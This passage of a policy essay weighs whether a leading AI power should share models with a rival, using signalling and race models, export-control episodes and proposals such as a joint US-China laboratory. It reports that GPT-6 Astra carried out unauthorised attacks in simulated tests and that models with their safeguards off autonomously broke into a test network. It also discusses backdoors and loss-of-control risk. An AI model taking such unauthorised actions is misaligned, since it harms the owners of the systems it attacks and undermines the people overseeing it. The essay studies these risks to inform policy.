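The remark was also weaker evidence of a wish to dominate than it sounded, because a leader plotting to trap its rival has good reason to keep quiet about it. Suppose a dominance-seeking government would make such a remark 20% of the time and a benign one, thinking of sales, 10% of the time. A rival that saw a 40% chance that the leader was benign should lower that estimate to 25%. If a dominance-seeking government would be more guarded, the estimate should fall by less. The remark was much better evidence about the sale itself, which Chinese officials could no longer mistake for a gesture of goodwill.

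Offering a better chip didn't solve the problem. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, which is considerably more powerful than the H20. The Chinese government then required its companies to get approval before buying any. In the spring of 2026 Graylin wrote that, judging by Lutnick's recent remarks, China had bought none. He added that most Chinese models were still designed for Nvidia chips and that China's own chips were one to two generations behind, so China gave up a lot by refusing the H200. Beijing seems to have thought that independence mattered more, or at least that its chipmakers needed the customers.

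Chinese companies could still rent American chips in datacentres outside China, but by the autumn Washington was restricting this too. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November, requires a licence to send advanced chips to foreign datacentres that supply Chinese companies with significant computing power. The datacentres must also investigate who owns their customers. A Chinese developer that had planned its next model around rented American chips could now lose access to them and have its ownership investigated.

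### The June 2026 suspension

Non-Chinese customers lost access to American AI most abruptly in 2026. On 12 June the US government issued an export control order covering Anthropic's two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic responded by switching both off for all users. Two weeks later the government let it restore Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American organisations, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). More than 100 companies and institutions got it back, including many of the largest American firms. OpenAI meanwhile delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limited it to a small group of vetted partners.

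Officials worried that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would misuse the models. Jacob Helberg, a US official, later said the brief curbs on foreign access were meant to keep infrastructure safe, according to The Star's *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep* (2026). A benign government could easily have given the same order for the same reason. The order made no demands of foreign users and was not an attempt to coerce anybody.

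It still showed foreign users that they could lose the best models overnight through no fault of their own, and American organisations were first to regain access to Mythos 5. China had learned something similar in 1989, when Washington cut off military sales after Tiananmen Square, but this time the customers included America's friends. A legal commentary listed by Just Security called the breadth of the order "unprecedented". Another article there describes India hedging against heavy reliance on American technology as American export policy becomes less predictable.

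Farrell and Newman had found that the United States lacked the institutions to cut a country off from the internet. Export control law now let it cut off a country's access to AI models on American computers. The order took effect within hours because the government had to give it to only one company. A hospital that had downloaded an open-weight model on 11 June could still have used it on the 13th.

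Washington can also tighten terms without cutting anyone off. The November chip rule imposed new licence requirements on Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because officials thought chips sent there were especially likely to be diverted. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. The Commerce Department published the rule the same week it named its 33 export packages, so a Malaysian company could have been choosing a package when it learned that it now needed a licence for the chips.

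### American reliance on Chinese models

Many American companies now rely on Chinese AI. In late 2024, Chinese open-weight models handled less than 2% of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. By 2026, they accounted for roughly 61% of the usage among its top models, according to Lawfare.

The House Homeland Security Committee regards Chinese openness as a deliberate state strategy to make other countries dependent, but publishing weights is an awkward way to do that.

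Neither of Farrell and Newman's two effects applies well here. Beijing can't recall weights that a company has already downloaded, and Graylin points out that Chinese laboratories can't track in detail how people use models on their own machines. Some customers also don't need much help from their supplier. The maker of the coding tool Cursor, for example, retrained Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and presented the result as its own coding model.

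Some of the risk remains, though. A downloaded model could contain a backdoor. It also goes out of date within months, so companies that have built products around a Chinese family of models will want the next one, and the export controls Beijing proposed in October could keep them from getting it. Graylin reports that MiniMax earns about 70% of its revenue from foreign customers who use its models over the internet instead of downloading them. Those customers could lose access as suddenly as Anthropic's did.

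For most American companies, losing the next Chinese model would be only an expense and a nuisance, since American models are at least as good. It would be worse for a company that had built its products around one family of Chinese models and kept no alternative ready.

Chinese officials would surely see a bid for dependence in American models that Washington can switch off, since the American legislators on the committee suspected one even in weights that nobody can take back. Giving up the power to switch the models off would remove one reason for suspicion, but others would remain.

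### What a recipient could check

A recipient can find out how dependent an offer would make it by asking whether it could run, modify and eventually replace the system without the supplier. It could test this itself by disconnecting the system from the supplier for a month to see what stops working. It could also have its own engineers retrain the model for a new task, and time how long a hospital or a bank takes to move to another model.

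Access to a model like Mythos makes the recipient dependent because the provider can withdraw it. Chips create less dependence because they keep working after delivery, but a country that has written all its software for Nvidia's chips will find them hard to replace. Sharing a model's weights can avoid dependence if the recipient has the computing power to use them. But an American model that ran well only on Nvidia's newest chips would leave China as dependent on hardware as it had been on access.

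These checks measure the recipient's exposure but are weaker evidence of the leader's motives, since a frightened benign leader also wants to be able to take its gift back. Suppose that, among leaders that offer something, 70% of benign ones and 95% of dominance seekers insist on revocable terms. A rival that initially puts the chance that the leader is benign at 40% should lower it to 33% after a revocable offer and raise it to 80% after an irrevocable one.

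The recipient should also look at whether the supplier has said that dependence is the goal. A denial is weak evidence, since any supplier can make one, but an admission deserves more weight because it makes the technology harder to sell, as Lutnick found. The recipient should pay most attention to what officials tell their own legislators and voters, because there they have to justify the deal by what their country gets out of it.

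## Is the reassurance worth the added risk of catastrophe?

A leader that hands over a model for good sends a more convincing signal than one that can take it back. But it then has no way to stop the recipient from misusing the model or losing it to thieves, so a gift that convinces the rival could still leave everybody less safe. Sharing pays only if

*fall in the chance of war* × *harm of war* > *rise in the chance of other catastrophes* × *harm of those catastrophes*.

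Suppose, for illustration, that sharing a capability cuts the chance of war over the next decade from 5% to 3% but raises the chance of some other catastrophe from 3% to 4%. Sharing is then worthwhile only if war would be more than half as bad as the other catastrophe. If war would kill 100 million people and the other catastrophe 150 million, sharing would save 2 million lives on average through the lower risk of war and lose 1.5 million through the higher risk of catastrophe. If the other catastrophe would kill 300 million, sharing would lose 3 million lives on average, more than it would save.

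Even a 2-point fall in the risk of war is not easy to achieve, because a change in the rival's beliefs prevents a war only if it changes what the rival does. In an earlier example, a gift lowered the rival's estimate that the leader sought dominance from 60% to 43%. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a crisis makes the rival consider a major attack, and a 10% chance that its threshold of suspicion for attacking lies between those two figures. The gift then prevents a war 2% of the time. It may also prevent war by making dominance harder for the leader to achieve, an effect that doesn't depend on trust.

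The answer also depends heavily on which catastrophe the gift makes more likely.

| Added catastrophe | Harm, if war counts as 100 | Largest rise in its chance that a 2-point fall in the chance of war would justify |
|---|---|---|
| A cyberattack that blacks out a large region | 5 | 40 points |
| An engineered pandemic as deadly as the war | 100 | 2 points |
| Loss of control of an AI system, ending civilisation | 1,000 | 0.2 points |

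The harms in the table are invented too, and the 1,000 is the most open to dispute. Someone who gives great weight to future generations would choose a much larger number, and then almost any rise in extinction risk would outweigh the war.

### What could a recipient do with the model?

A recipient could use a shared model to attack the leader's computer networks or anyone else's. AI models became much better at this during 2026. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every run they completed, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Constantin's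 *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience.

The test had no security team watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start, so a well-defended company might have stopped it. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also reports that the model solved none of the firm's "Elite" challenges, though it solved 39% of the hard ones, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

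The institute had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so its results don't describe what a member of the public could do with the models. They are a better guide to what a state with the weights could do, because a state could remove the safeguards itself.

The evidence on biology is more mixed. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found the model highly capable on biology benchmarks, but not distinctly better than earlier models. Its findings about safeguards matter more for sharing. OpenAI's safeguards include separate filters that check for dangerous biological requests. When SecureBio tested an early version with those filters off, the model rarely refused requests for help evading screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused them all. With the full safeguards on, every version always refused. But a recipient that had the weights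 would not be constrained by any of these safeguards.

It is harder to estimate how much a model's advice helps somebody who wants to make a biological weapon. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reexamined the transcripts of a 2025 trial in which AI had failed to make novices better at laboratory work, and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 advise more accurately, so the trial's comforting result may already be out of date. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, add that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. Turner (2026), however, warns in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* that benchmark scores are far from being estimates of real-world risk. Nobody can yet convert those scores into the percentages that the inequality needs.

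Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. It could do so because it controlled the models they were using. A leader that had handed its weights to a rival could not detect or block such use of the rival's copy.

### Thieves and accidents

A large state has its own biologists and hackers, so a small group with neither might gain more from a shared model than the recipient would. Such a group would probably have to steal it. Suppose the leader has a 5% chance each year of losing its best model to criminals or terrorists. If the recipient guards its copy equally well, the yearly chance that they get at least one copy is 9.75%. If the recipient has a 15% chance of losing its copy, the combined chance is about 19%.

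The recipient might have built something similar within eight months anyway. In that case, the gift adds to the danger only until then, and the added risk is about 9.5 points instead of 14. But a gift that is safer for this reason is also less convincing.

Sharing powerful AI systems with a rival also increases the number of states that could lose control of one. In September the AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. If two states each had an independent 2% chance of a disastrous loss of control, the chance of at least one disaster would be just under 4%.

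But sharing a model that the leader has tested for months could reduce this danger if the recipient used it instead of rushing out its own. Sharing training methods is riskier because the recipient could use them to build untested systems.

Sharing also has a safety benefit, because a recipient with its own copy could check the leader's warnings without relying on the leader's goodwill. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* considers two competing laboratories, each with private evidence about danger. Either might exaggerate a warning to slow the other down, so even compelling evidence may not lead them to act together. Warnings are most credible when the rival is nearly able to verify them itself.

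### When is a closer race more dangerous?

People usually fear that narrowing a capability gap will lead both sides to neglect safety to win. A 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman shows how this could happen. Each competitor starts with a certain capability and gives up some performance to make its system safer. The competitor with the best performance always wins, and the amount it gave up for safety determines the chance of disaster.

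Suppose complete safety requires giving up 1 unit of performance, and the laggard is so desperate to win that it gives up none. A leader that is 0.8 units ahead can give up almost 0.8 for safety and still win, leaving a 20% chance of disaster. If sharing capabilities cuts its lead to 0.2, it can give up only 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) shows that the opposite can also happen. In its model, two states learn about a risky technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker one that it understands better. The first to deploy successfully wins, but either state may cause a disaster. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by *e*, a parameter called enmity.

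In one numerical example, a state has an 11% chance of causing a disaster if it deploys the best version it can build, but a 1% chance if it deploys a version one step below its best. A laggard that catches up can therefore match its earlier performance at much lower risk.

A simplified version of the laggard's choice shows why enmity matters. Suppose the laggard will certainly lose unless it deploys now, and deploying gives it a 9% chance of winning and an 11% chance of disaster. Let *e* be how bad it considers losing to its rival, on a scale where disaster is 1. The expected harm is *e* if it waits and 0.11 + 0.8*e* if it deploys, so it deploys when *e* is above 0.55.

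If *e* is 0.7, a gift that lets the laggard catch up leads it to take a fairly safe gamble instead of a reckless one, so the risk of catastrophe falls. If *e* is 0.4, the laggard would have waited without the gift, but after catching up it may deploy at a 1% risk, so the overall risk rises. The full model has the same pattern. Closing the gap lowers the risk when enmity is high and the laggard's technology is good enough to give it a real chance, but raises the risk when enmity is moderate or the laggard was too weak to try.

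These results assume that a disaster is worse for both states than losing. The model therefore doesn't cover a government that would rather risk annihilation than accept American dominance. The results also assume that the states settle on the least dangerous equilibrium and, in the main version, that they can eventually learn to use the technology without risk. Stafford and colleagues warn against treating the model as general advice to widen or close gaps, and suggest that reducing enmity may work better.

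A rival that trusts the leader expects to suffer less if the leader wins, so its enmity, *e*, is lower. In this model, lower enmity never raises the minimum risk of disaster. Sharing capabilities therefore makes the race safer in one way if it convinces the rival of the leader's good intentions, but it narrows the gap between them, perhaps dangerously, whether or not the rival is convinced.

Sharing only safety research can also backfire in this model. In an example where *e* is 0.3, both states deploy their most powerful versions at every stage if the chance of disaster each time is below about 17%. Above about 20%, they can both hold back. A safety improvement that cut the chance from 21% to 16% could therefore make a disaster more likely overall, because both states would start taking a risk they had previously avoided.

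The recipient of a gift also learns how capable the leader is. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) finds that states compete less when they discover they are far apart in capability, but cut back drastically on safety when they discover they are close. Public knowledge of capabilities is safer overall unless the race is highly decisive, meaning that a tiny lead in performance almost guarantees victory. Information made races more dangerous in the Armstrong model because that model is the extreme case of a decisive race.

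This gives only limited support for sharing models, because the calming effect comes from states discovering a large gap in capability, and sharing tends to close that gap. A leader might do better to let its rival test a model without handing it over. The theory also assumes that two states choose their safety spending once, without seeing each other's choice. A 2022 draft of *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds that the danger grows if the loser's system can also cause a disaster. Laggards tend to cut more corners on safety, and each side is tempted to leave the cost of safety to the other.

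Sharing technology with a rival can harm the country that shares it even without a catastrophe. *Geopolitical Frictions and Technology Transfers* (Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2025) models a leader that can give a laggard technology useful for both consumer goods and weapons. The gift makes the two countries richer in total, but it also leads both to arm more. When the gap between them is large and peace is insecure, the extra arming can leave the leader worse off, so it refuses to share. Patent flows between countries from 1995 to 2018 fit this pattern, with fewer going from leaders to laggards where there was conflict. The model assumes the countries know everything about each other, so a gift can't reassure anyone. It therefore probably overstates the case against sharing with a rival that is arming mainly out of fear.

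### Sharing in return for restraint

In all of these models, the recipient can keep racing after it gets the technology. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) considers a bargain in which the recipient stops racing. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power and checks that they aren't building bombs.

In the model, two states can research AI, and nobody knows in advance which discovery will produce a transformative system. Research costs money and sometimes causes accidents that hurt both states. Under the bargain, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. It keeps the final breakthrough for itself. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts researching, the deal ends for good and the race resumes.

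The laggard gets a steady supply of tested technology without paying for research, the leader is sure to finish first, and both have fewer accidents. This is the best case for sharing on safety grounds because sharing reduces the chance of other catastrophes, which makes the right-hand side of the inequality negative.

Whether the two states will agree depends on the gap. If basic discoveries bring little benefit, a laggard that is far enough behind will give up, with or without a deal. If they bring moderate benefits and the stakes of the final breakthrough are high, the gap may have to be neither too large nor too small. In one numerical example, the deal holds only when the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. At one, the laggard would rather try to overtake. At three or more, the leader is so likely to win anyway that it would rather keep its discoveries. If losing the race would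 cost either state only a quarter as much, the leader refuses at every gap, because it has less to fear from a race. (The model counts the gap in discoveries, so nobody can read off whether eight months is the right distance.)

Sharing technology can work where money would not. If the leader paid the laggard to stop, the laggard would fall further behind until the leader no longer needed to pay. A laggard that foresaw this might refuse the money and race. Because sharing keeps the gap constant, the laggard can always threaten to start racing again. The main model assumes that each state sees everything the other does, but Stafford and Trager find that a deal can sometimes survive even if one state can't tell whether the other is cheating. For example, the leader might hand over discoveries on fixed dates, so that the laggard doesn't need to know when the leader has made a new one.

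Sharing AI to reassure a rival has been compared to the bargain behind the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons insisted on help with civilian nuclear technology before agreeing to a treaty that let five powers keep the bomb. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. The treaty probably deserves some of the credit, though alliances also helped. But some studies find that countries that received civilian help were more likely to seek the bomb. This problem would be worse with AI, because its civilian and military uses are so hard to separate.

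The bargain also does little to reassure the laggard. It guarantees that the leader reaches the breakthrough first, which a dominance-seeking leader would want at least as much as a benign one, so both would offer it. The laggard has to accept the result and hope the leader is benign. The model also doesn't let the laggard attack, though a frightened rival might do so as the breakthrough came near.

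### The danger of refusing to share

A fair comparison has to include the risk if the leader shares nothing and both states keep racing. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that this race is already extremely dangerous under the assumptions used to justify it. Those who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. If both assumptions are right, a rival has good reason to attack before the leader finishes.

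The same assumptions make losing control more likely and more harmful. A system able to overwhelm every army would be catastrophic if nobody could control it. It would also have to improve too quickly for rivals to keep up or intervene, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. Even if control succeeded, the few people in charge would have a decisive advantage over everyone else in their country, including Congress and the courts. Winning the race would be worthwhile only if a state avoided all three dangers.

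Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the leader to race without a serious risk of war. Its rivals might not understand what is at stake, but then it would not need to race them. It might keep its project secret, which they think unlikely given the energy and computing power needed. Or its rivals might believe they could win, which requires a race so close that nobody has time for safety. Sharing a lot of AI capability with a rival could easily produce the third situation, so it might prevent an attack but still make a disaster more likely.

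Their preferred answer is for both states to hold back and check that the other is doing the same. They describe the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back as long as it expects the other to. In their example, each gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. (Their table prints these last two figures the other way round, which contradicts their explanation.) If *h* is the chance that the other state holds back, doing the same pays when

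10*h* > 2*h* + (1 − *h*),

or when *h* is above one in nine. A state that disliked racing this much would need very little trust. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025), a shorter version of the argument, concludes that the worse racing would be, the less perfect the checks have to be.

Katzke and Futerman's warning about racing is a strong reason to doubt that refusing to share is the safe choice. If continued racing carries a 10% chance of losing control, a gift that helped to end the race and halved that chance would be expected to save lives. But their argument supports slowing down more than it supports sharing, because a gift that gave the race a second strong competitor would add to the danger if neither state slowed down.

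Their case also assumes, only for the sake of argument, that AI would give a decisive advantage. If James Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would survive, racing is less dangerous than they suggest, but China also needs reassurance less. A leader that doubts the advantage would be decisive therefore has little reason to accept a large added risk to send a signal. A leader that expects a decisive advantage should probably look first for a way to stop the race.

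### Does danger make the signal stronger?

A gift is more convincing when the leader sacrifices more to make it, and danger to the leader can partly have the same effect. In the running example, a benign leader valued its lead at 3 and the rival's trust at 5, while a dominance seeker valued them at 10 and 6. A gift had to be at least 0.6 of the lead to deter a dominance seeker. Suppose sharing also exposes the leader to attacks on its own networks, a loss of 2 for either type. A gift of 0.4 is now enough, because a dominance seeker would lose 4 + 2 = 6, which is all it gains from the rival's trust.

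The benign leader does worse, though. It loses 1.2 from its lead and 2 from the danger, or 3.2 in total, when it could have sent an equally convincing signal without the danger and lost only 1.8. If the loss from the danger were more than 5, it wouldn't share at all. A benign leader should therefore prefer to signal by giving up some of its lead, which a dominance seeker values much more than it does, rather than by accepting a danger that both dislike equally.

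Endangering the whole world is a much worse way to show benign intent than making a sacrifice that falls only on the sender. Suppose sharing an AI capability adds one percentage point to the chance of a pandemic that would kill 100 million people, spread evenly across the world. The expected toll is a million deaths, about 40,000 of them in the United States, which has about 4% of the world's population. A president who cared only about Americans would count only those 40,000, so the other 960,000 would add nothing to the signal's credibility. Most of the people at risk would also have had no say in the decision.

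A danger to the world can reverse the signal, because a benign leader may care more about foreigners than a dominance seeker does. Suppose the benign leader counts the danger as a loss of 4 and the dominance seeker counts it as 1. If the gift is 0.4 of the lead, the benign leader would lose 1.2 from the gift and 4 from the danger, a total of 5.2, to gain trust worth 5, so it refuses. The dominance seeker would lose 4 from the gift and 1 from the danger, a total of 5, to gain trust worth 6, so it shares. A rival that understood this would be alarmed by the gift, and its own people would also be at risk from the pandemic.

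## How could an offer to share be made believable?

If the United States gave China what it called its best AI model, China could test that model but not a better one that the Americans had kept back. Goldstein and Salib (2025), *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, identifies this as the main obstacle to sharing and asks what would stop a state from secretly building a stronger model and handing its rival an inferior one.

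In the running example, a dominance seeker loses 10 by giving away its whole lead and gains trust worth 6, so it refuses. If it instead hands over a second-best model that accounts for only 40% of the lead, and China believes it has received the best, the dominance seeker loses only 4 and comes out ahead by 2. An honest benign leader loses 3 and gains trust worth 5, so it also comes out ahead by 2, and China would see the same offer from both.

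A risk of exposure changes the dominance seeker's choice. Suppose that if China found the hidden model, the dominance seeker would gain no trust and would lose another 10 from the resulting hostility. Cheating would then no longer be worthwhile once the chance of discovery passed one in eight. So China needs some way to look for a better model, but it doesn't need to be certain that none exists.

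### A laboratory that both rivals own

Goldstein and Salib propose that the two governments set up a joint laboratory and make it the best in the world. As long as nobody outside the laboratory has better AI, each country knows that it isn't behind. Goldstein and Salib prefer this to disarmament because a state that gives up missiles can spend the money on schools, whereas one that gives up frontier AI also gives up new medicines and economic growth.

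The laboratory would combine the staff, knowledge and intellectual property of a leading American developer and a leading Chinese one, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. Both governments would put their AI investment into it. It would train one base model and adapt it into two versions, one for each country's politics and values. The two countries would also split the computing power used to run models roughly equally, since a country with 1/10,000 as much could run only 1/10,000 as many copies.

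The equal split may be the largest sacrifice for the United States. Suppose it has 90 units of computing power and China has 9, roughly matching the ownership of leading AI chips at the end of 2025. If the split covered all of it, each country would have 49.5 units, and China would have more than five times as much as before. A leader seeking dominance would find that harder to accept than the loss of any single model. But if China's half stayed in American datacentres, the United States could switch it off in a crisis.

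Joint training would ease the fear of backdoors, because Chinese engineers would handle the data and the training themselves, much as they would if China retrained an American model. It would also create a new worry, because each country would rely on a model whose weaknesses the other knew well from running a closely related one.

### What would stop a secret rival project?

Goldstein and Salib expect money and talent to keep the laboratory ahead, but they don't explain how either country would catch the other running a better project elsewhere. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that the more members invest in a joint project, the less likely one of them is to be hiding another of similar size. If both countries put two-thirds of their computing power into the laboratory, it would have 66 units and the United States could have at most 30 in a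 secret project. If they put in only one-third, the laboratory would have 33 units and the United States could have up to 60 elsewhere.

That argument concerned a project for the United States and its allies, and according to the same proposal, adversaries probably wouldn't be invited to join. The argument also doesn't address cheating from inside the laboratory. A secret American project wouldn't have to start from nothing, because American staff could bring home everything the laboratory learned. The project could then spend all 30 of its units on the next improvement. Goldstein and Salib welcome leaks between the two countries' researchers, but leaks to a hidden national project would undo the plan.

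The laboratory would therefore need inspectors outside its walls, possibly with broad access. Under the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the United States and China would each run its own verification effort, building on its intelligence agencies, and a shared technical body would have to pass on everything it learned without filtering it. Any member could demand to inspect any site on another's territory. Applying these terms to a joint laboratory would open military datacentres to a rival, exposing many secrets unrelated to a hidden model.

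In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, Brundage proposes a global system of rewards for whistleblowers, like the bounties that American regulators pay for reports of financial fraud. Insiders could be rewarded for reporting, for example, a secret datacentre built from black-market chips or a laboratory that deceives auditors about which model they are testing.

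Such a system might not need many informants. If 50 people knew about a hidden model and each had a 0.3% chance of reporting it each year, the annual chance of exposure would be about 14%, just enough to deter the dominance seeker above. But an engineer who exposed a military project to a foreign government could face a long prison sentence, or worse in China. Brundage warns that the system would have to avoid putting whistleblowers in great danger or rewarding people who invent or stage violations.

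Some American officials may see no need for any of this. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns of a substantial risk that states would break an AI agreement, and so calls for checks that don't rely on goodwill. But it notes that the United States may not need to cooperate if chip controls and strong security preserve its lead.

### Who would work there, and who would guard it?

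It might be easy to find researchers willing to work together. According to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other two countries, and China overtook Britain as the Americans' largest partner in 2017. Governments would be harder to persuade. Each would suspect the other's staff of spying, and either could quietly keep its best people at home.

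Thieves would also have more places to steal the model from, since both countries would hold a complete copy. Other plans for international projects are designed to keep the weights in fewer hands. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* recommends that the project have at least a short monopoly on artificial general intelligence, partly because that would make the weights easier to secure. It also recommends that no single country control superintelligence. A comment on *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance* suggests giving the founding members encrypted pieces of the weights instead of whole copies.

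If the model were split into pieces and could run only with all of them, neither a thief nor a member could use it alone. But Goldstein and Salib's laboratory reassures China by giving it a model of its own, and a piece that China could use only with American consent would not do that.

Trump has ruled out combining American and Chinese AI efforts, so the laboratory is unlikely to be created in the near future. China might also object that a laboratory that included OpenAI's staff would be largely American.

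### Osgood's small steps

A leader could begin with something much smaller. In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood published a plan for reversing the arms race, called Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-reduction (GRIT). One side would take a small conciliatory step without waiting for a treaty, invite the other to reciprocate, and take a larger step if it did.

Osgood had been promoting the idea for some time. In a talk to Harvard students, reported in the student newspaper as *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961), he said an initiative should be peaceful in itself and set an example the other side could copy. His examples included withdrawing from some foreign bases and making America's early warning system work in both directions, to show that the United States did not intend to strike first.

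Osgood's rules, which Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) reprinted from his book, required the initiator to announce each step publicly before taking it, as part of a deliberate policy to reduce tension. The steps should come in different fields and places, and grow riskier only as the other side reciprocated. The initiator should also continue for a considerable time even without an immediate response.

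President Kennedy tried something similar in June 1963, when he announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Five days later Nikita Khrushchev ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers. The two governments agreed on a hotline within ten days of Kennedy's speech and signed a partial test ban that summer.

Historians can't be sure that Kennedy was following Osgood. The Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), by Matthew Bunn, says Kennedy knew Osgood's book. But Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, said that he hadn't heard of GRIT until many years later and that Kennedy had planned nothing beyond the speech. Bidgood, a researcher on nuclear nonproliferation, found the book listed among Kennedy's papers, sent by a man in Michigan, but this doesn't show that Kennedy had read it.

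The thaw had stalled by autumn. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, quoted in Clinton St. Quarterly, blamed objections from allies, especially West Germany, and the approaching American election. The Soviets had also begun to offer their own initiatives, and Washington feared losing control of the process. Bunn notes that some reciprocal steps continued under President Johnson.

### Why small steps teach a rival slowly

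Small steps limit what the leader can lose if its rival takes advantage of them. Most of the gestures of 1963 left both sides' later options open. But, as in Kydd's model, a leader seeking dominance can also make such gestures without losing much, so each one is only weak evidence of good intentions.

Weak evidence can add up. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 40% chance that the leader is benign, benign leaders always take the next step, and one in ten of the remaining dominance seekers drops out at each step. After ten steps, the rival should put the chance that the leader is benign at 66%. It would take 19 steps to bring the chance that the leader seeks dominance below 17%, the level at which a cyberattack stopped being worthwhile in the earlier example. At one step a quarter, that would take nearly five years, during which the models would change greatly.

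This calculation is also optimistic, because it assumes that some dominance seekers drop out at every step. If they all stayed in until the one step that would end their advantage, the rival would learn nothing from the earlier steps. Bidgood cites a similar objection from the political scientist Nicholas Wheeler, that GRIT cannot ensure that a state which behaves well when the stakes are small will do so when they are large.

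Early steps in sharing AI are also hard to make both reversible and convincing. Bunn describes Osgood's steps as small and reversible enough to protect American security, yet large enough to convince the other side. Kennedy could have resumed nuclear testing, but the side that leads in AI can't take back a model's weights once it has shared them. It could start by sharing warnings about software flaws, then offer temporary access to a model, and only later hand over the weights of an old one. The first two steps would be easy to stop but would reveal little about its intentions.

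The recipient needs something to offer in return. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI projects. Such a pledge is easy to make, so it would be more credible if the recipient also did something visible, such as letting inspectors into a datacentre.

### Should the recipient reward every gift?

Osgood wanted each side to reward the other's good behaviour, but rewards can make good behaviour less informative. Haynes and Yoder (2024), in *Trust, cooperation, and the tradeoffs of reciprocity*, show that when a state reliably reciprocates, hostile states also have a strong incentive to cooperate. If the state reciprocates less, it learns more from others' cooperation but loses the cooperation that hostile states would have offered for the reward. They illustrate the dilemma with British foreign policy before the First World War.

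A recipient that stays on its guard, as Yoder suggested earlier, therefore risks getting no technology. If China fully rewards a gift of half the American lead, a leader will make the gift whether benign or not, so China is sure to get the technology but learns nothing about American intentions. If China offers only half the reward, only a benign leader will make the gift. China then learns whether the leader is benign, but if it initially put the chance of that at 40%, it had a 60% chance of getting nothing.

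China should reward the gift generously and take the technology if it mainly wants to be harder to dominate. But if it has to decide whether to trust the United States for the next decade, it may do better to hold back some of the reward.

### Sharing the benefits or sharing the power

A leader could share what its AI produces without sharing the AI. It might send money, new medicines or better defences against disease, or let the recipient use a model under supervision. These benefits leave the balance of power roughly unchanged. The leader shares power if it hands over model weights or offensive weapons, or lets the recipient veto what the leader builds and deploys. Benefits can also shift power, since a large enough payment that nobody can take back makes the recipient stronger.

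Sharing the benefits of AI is safer than sharing its capabilities, but it is poor evidence of restraint. If a package of medicines and cash costs either type of leader 2, both types will send it to gain trust worth 5 or 6. The package may still be useful as payment for something specific, such as a halt to a dangerous project. But the recipient would have to believe that the payments would continue after it had fallen further behind. Other states might also speed up their own projects so that they could be paid to halt them.

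A veto is more interesting because a country seeking dominance would give up a great deal by granting one, while a hostile recipient would not get a model to misuse. China, for example, could veto the deployment of a US system that threatened it. Washington could ignore a veto that existed only on paper, but if each country held an encrypted piece of the model's weights, neither could run the model without the other.

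That arrangement has the same weakness as a gift of weights, because the United States might have kept a complete copy. It would also let either government shut down a model that hospitals and banks in both countries relied on, so a trade dispute could become an emergency.

### What would outsiders have to verify?

Brundage sets out what outsiders would need to believe with high confidence before they could regard an AI developer as harmless:

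- It won't cause a catastrophe by accident, help others cause one, or let thieves steal technology that they could use to do so.
- Its statements about risks and safeguards are complete and accurate.
- Its statements about how people use its technology are complete and accurate.
- It isn't planning to harm others, and outsiders would see signs of any change early enough to respond.

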